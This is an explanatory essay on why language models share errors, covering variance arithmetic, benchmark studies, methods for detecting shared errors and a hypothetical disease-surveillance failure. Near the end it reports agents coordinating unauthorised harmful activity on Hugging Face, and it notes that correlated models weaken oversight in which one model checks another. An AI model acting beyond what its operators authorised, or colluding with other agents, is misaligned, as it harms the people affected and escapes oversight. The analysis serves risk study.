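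A signal that none of the models receives is the extreme case. Let the number to be estimated be A + B, where every model receives A and none receives anything related to B. The best that any model can do about B is to assume its average value, so all of them make the same error there. If B contributes variance *u*, and each model's own mistakes about A contribute variance *v*, then

s² = u + v and r = u/(u + v)

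The average of *N* models has variance *u* + *v*/*N*. Adding models can remove the mistakes about A but leaves all of *u*.

### Why better models may err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. In the formula above, better training reduces *v* and leaves *u* unchanged, so *r* rises towards 1 even if nothing gets worse. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones.

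Suppose *u* is 1 and *v* is 4. The correlation between two models is then 0.2, and the average of ten such models has variance 1.4. A single stronger model with the same missing signal but *v* reduced to 0.25 has a lower variance, 1.25. Two of these stronger models would have a higher correlation, 0.8, but only because their other errors are smaller. Neither the strong model nor any group of weak ones can get the variance below 1.

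Models can also agree more because they are right more often. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from OpenAI and Google measured properties of the same transcripts. The two companies' newer models agreed with each other more closely than their older ones had, partly because they had become much better at measuring a transcript's length. They still disagreed enough that a researcher who switched models might get different results.

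### When every model is wrong

A system that chooses one of its models' answers, by voting or any other rule, is wrong whenever all the answers are wrong. If this happens on a share β of questions, the system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models do not determine β.

Comparing models two at a time can't show how often three models all fail together. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But suppose instead that each model is the only one wrong on a quarter of the questions, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter. Each model is still wrong half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three now fail together on one question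 in four.

Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. The models all got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations between models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key or the automatic marking would look like a failure shared by every model. Still, a test of models on code showed a similar excess of shared failures.

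Even when one model has the right answer, the system has to recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote on only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a popular mistake could easily outvote the correct answer. Chen tried four methods of predicting which of 15 models to trust on each question, and none did much better than always using the best one. The same selection problem arises with specialised models.

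A system can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the test. It misses any case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the truth.

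### One strong model or several different ones

Gorbett and colleagues also worked out how much a different checker helps. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err on 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

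These correlations come from the study, which used 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal states. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading those states it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so accuracy is a better first criterion than family for choosing a second model.

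Choosing models that differ in the right way does seem to help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to compare the responses of 38 models. If two responses shrink more when compressed together than separately, they have some structure in common. Shared structure in responses to open-ended requests helped predict which models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This modest gain required no labelled examples.

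Diversity among AI agents has drawbacks, though Singer and Garzino Demo describe them as "often negligible" because the agents don't quarrel as people do. Ten models cost about ten times as much to run as one of the same size, and somebody has to settle their disagreements. Weak models can also drag a vote below the level of the strongest one, as the Colombian law results show.

Developers can also get some variety out of one model. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a system that searches the web for randomly chosen nouns, links what it finds to the question, and passes the links to a language model. PRISM changed a small Qwen model's responses more than switching to an OpenAI model would have. With it, models also correctly diagnosed rare diseases they had missed on their own. Random prompting can help when a model misses a diagnosis because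 it never considered the disease, but it can't supply a symptom that nobody recorded.

### An outbreak that every model misses

In a hypothetical case, health agencies in many countries use models from one family to watch hospital data for signs of a new infection. The earliest sign is a brief disturbance of the heartbeat, but software reduces each heart recording to one average per minute before any model receives it. Every hospital's model reports nothing unusual. A national agency's model summarises the reports and finds that the hospitals agree. The agency then checks with a second model from the same family, which receives the same averages and gives the same result. Each agreement looks like confirmation, although all the models lacked the same data.

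Some numbers show why more agencies would not help. Suppose each of ten agencies has a 70% chance of missing an outbreak in its first weeks. If they miss outbreaks independently, all ten miss the same one 2.8% of the time. If one outbreak in 20 also falls into a gap common to all of them, the figure is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 7.7%

With a hundred agencies, the independent misses almost disappear, but the shared 5% remains and becomes a single point of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse" and warns that it undermines the reliability that redundancy is meant to provide.

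Evidence supports parts of this account. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that British financial regulators have named concentration among model suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system. It adds that individual firms can neither see such a dependence from their own position nor fix it.

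Kim and colleagues simulated a similar failure in hiring. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure error alone, but it shows that twenty separate decisions can offer little protection.

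Models may also share gaps in what they know about less-documented places. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. Such gaps might matter for a system that reads local news for early reports of illness, though knowing facts about a script is different from reading a report written in it.

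The rest of the story is conjecture. Nobody has shown that disease surveillance depends on one model family or that a dangerous outbreak would happen to be one those models miss. No doctor could notice a strange cluster of patients, and no laboratory could find the pathogen. Chance would matter less if someone deliberately searched for the blind spot. The researchers who attacked KataGo did this, and their attack also won a few games against other Go programs.

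Missing an outbreak, and so losing a month's warning of an epidemic, could kill a great many people, but it would be far from ending civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates common-mode failure, in which one weakness disables several services under similar conditions, from a cascade, in which the failure of one service brings down the next. It argues that even widespread failure would not establish an existential outcome without an explanation of why people could not recover.

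In this example, buying a second model from another company would help little if it received the same averages. The agencies would do better to keep the original recordings, or to add a source that does not depend on heart data, such as tests for viruses in sewage.

### Blind in places and still dangerous

Evans and colleagues warn that belief in a single superintelligence leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace such disagreements to two ideas of what intelligence is. People who see intelligence as one universal capacity tend to see superintelligence as the main risk and look for a general solution, while those who see it as many separate capacities expect different threats in different fields.

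A system can do great harm without sensing everything, so knowing that it has blind spots is not enough to judge which risks are real. People cannot hear the ultrasound that bats use, yet they threaten many bat species. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws that could let a user gain extra privileges in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The system also drafted repairs, but an attacker could use the same skill whether or not the system could see shapes in moving dots.

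Large numbers of agents are no safeguard either. Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 attack on Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had authorised, and few of them refused. A more varied group might have included more agents that refused. But a group with harmful aims would be more capable and harder to stop if its members covered each other's blind spots. People might use a blind spot against a dangerous system, as Go players use rings of stones against KataGo, but they would have to find it first.
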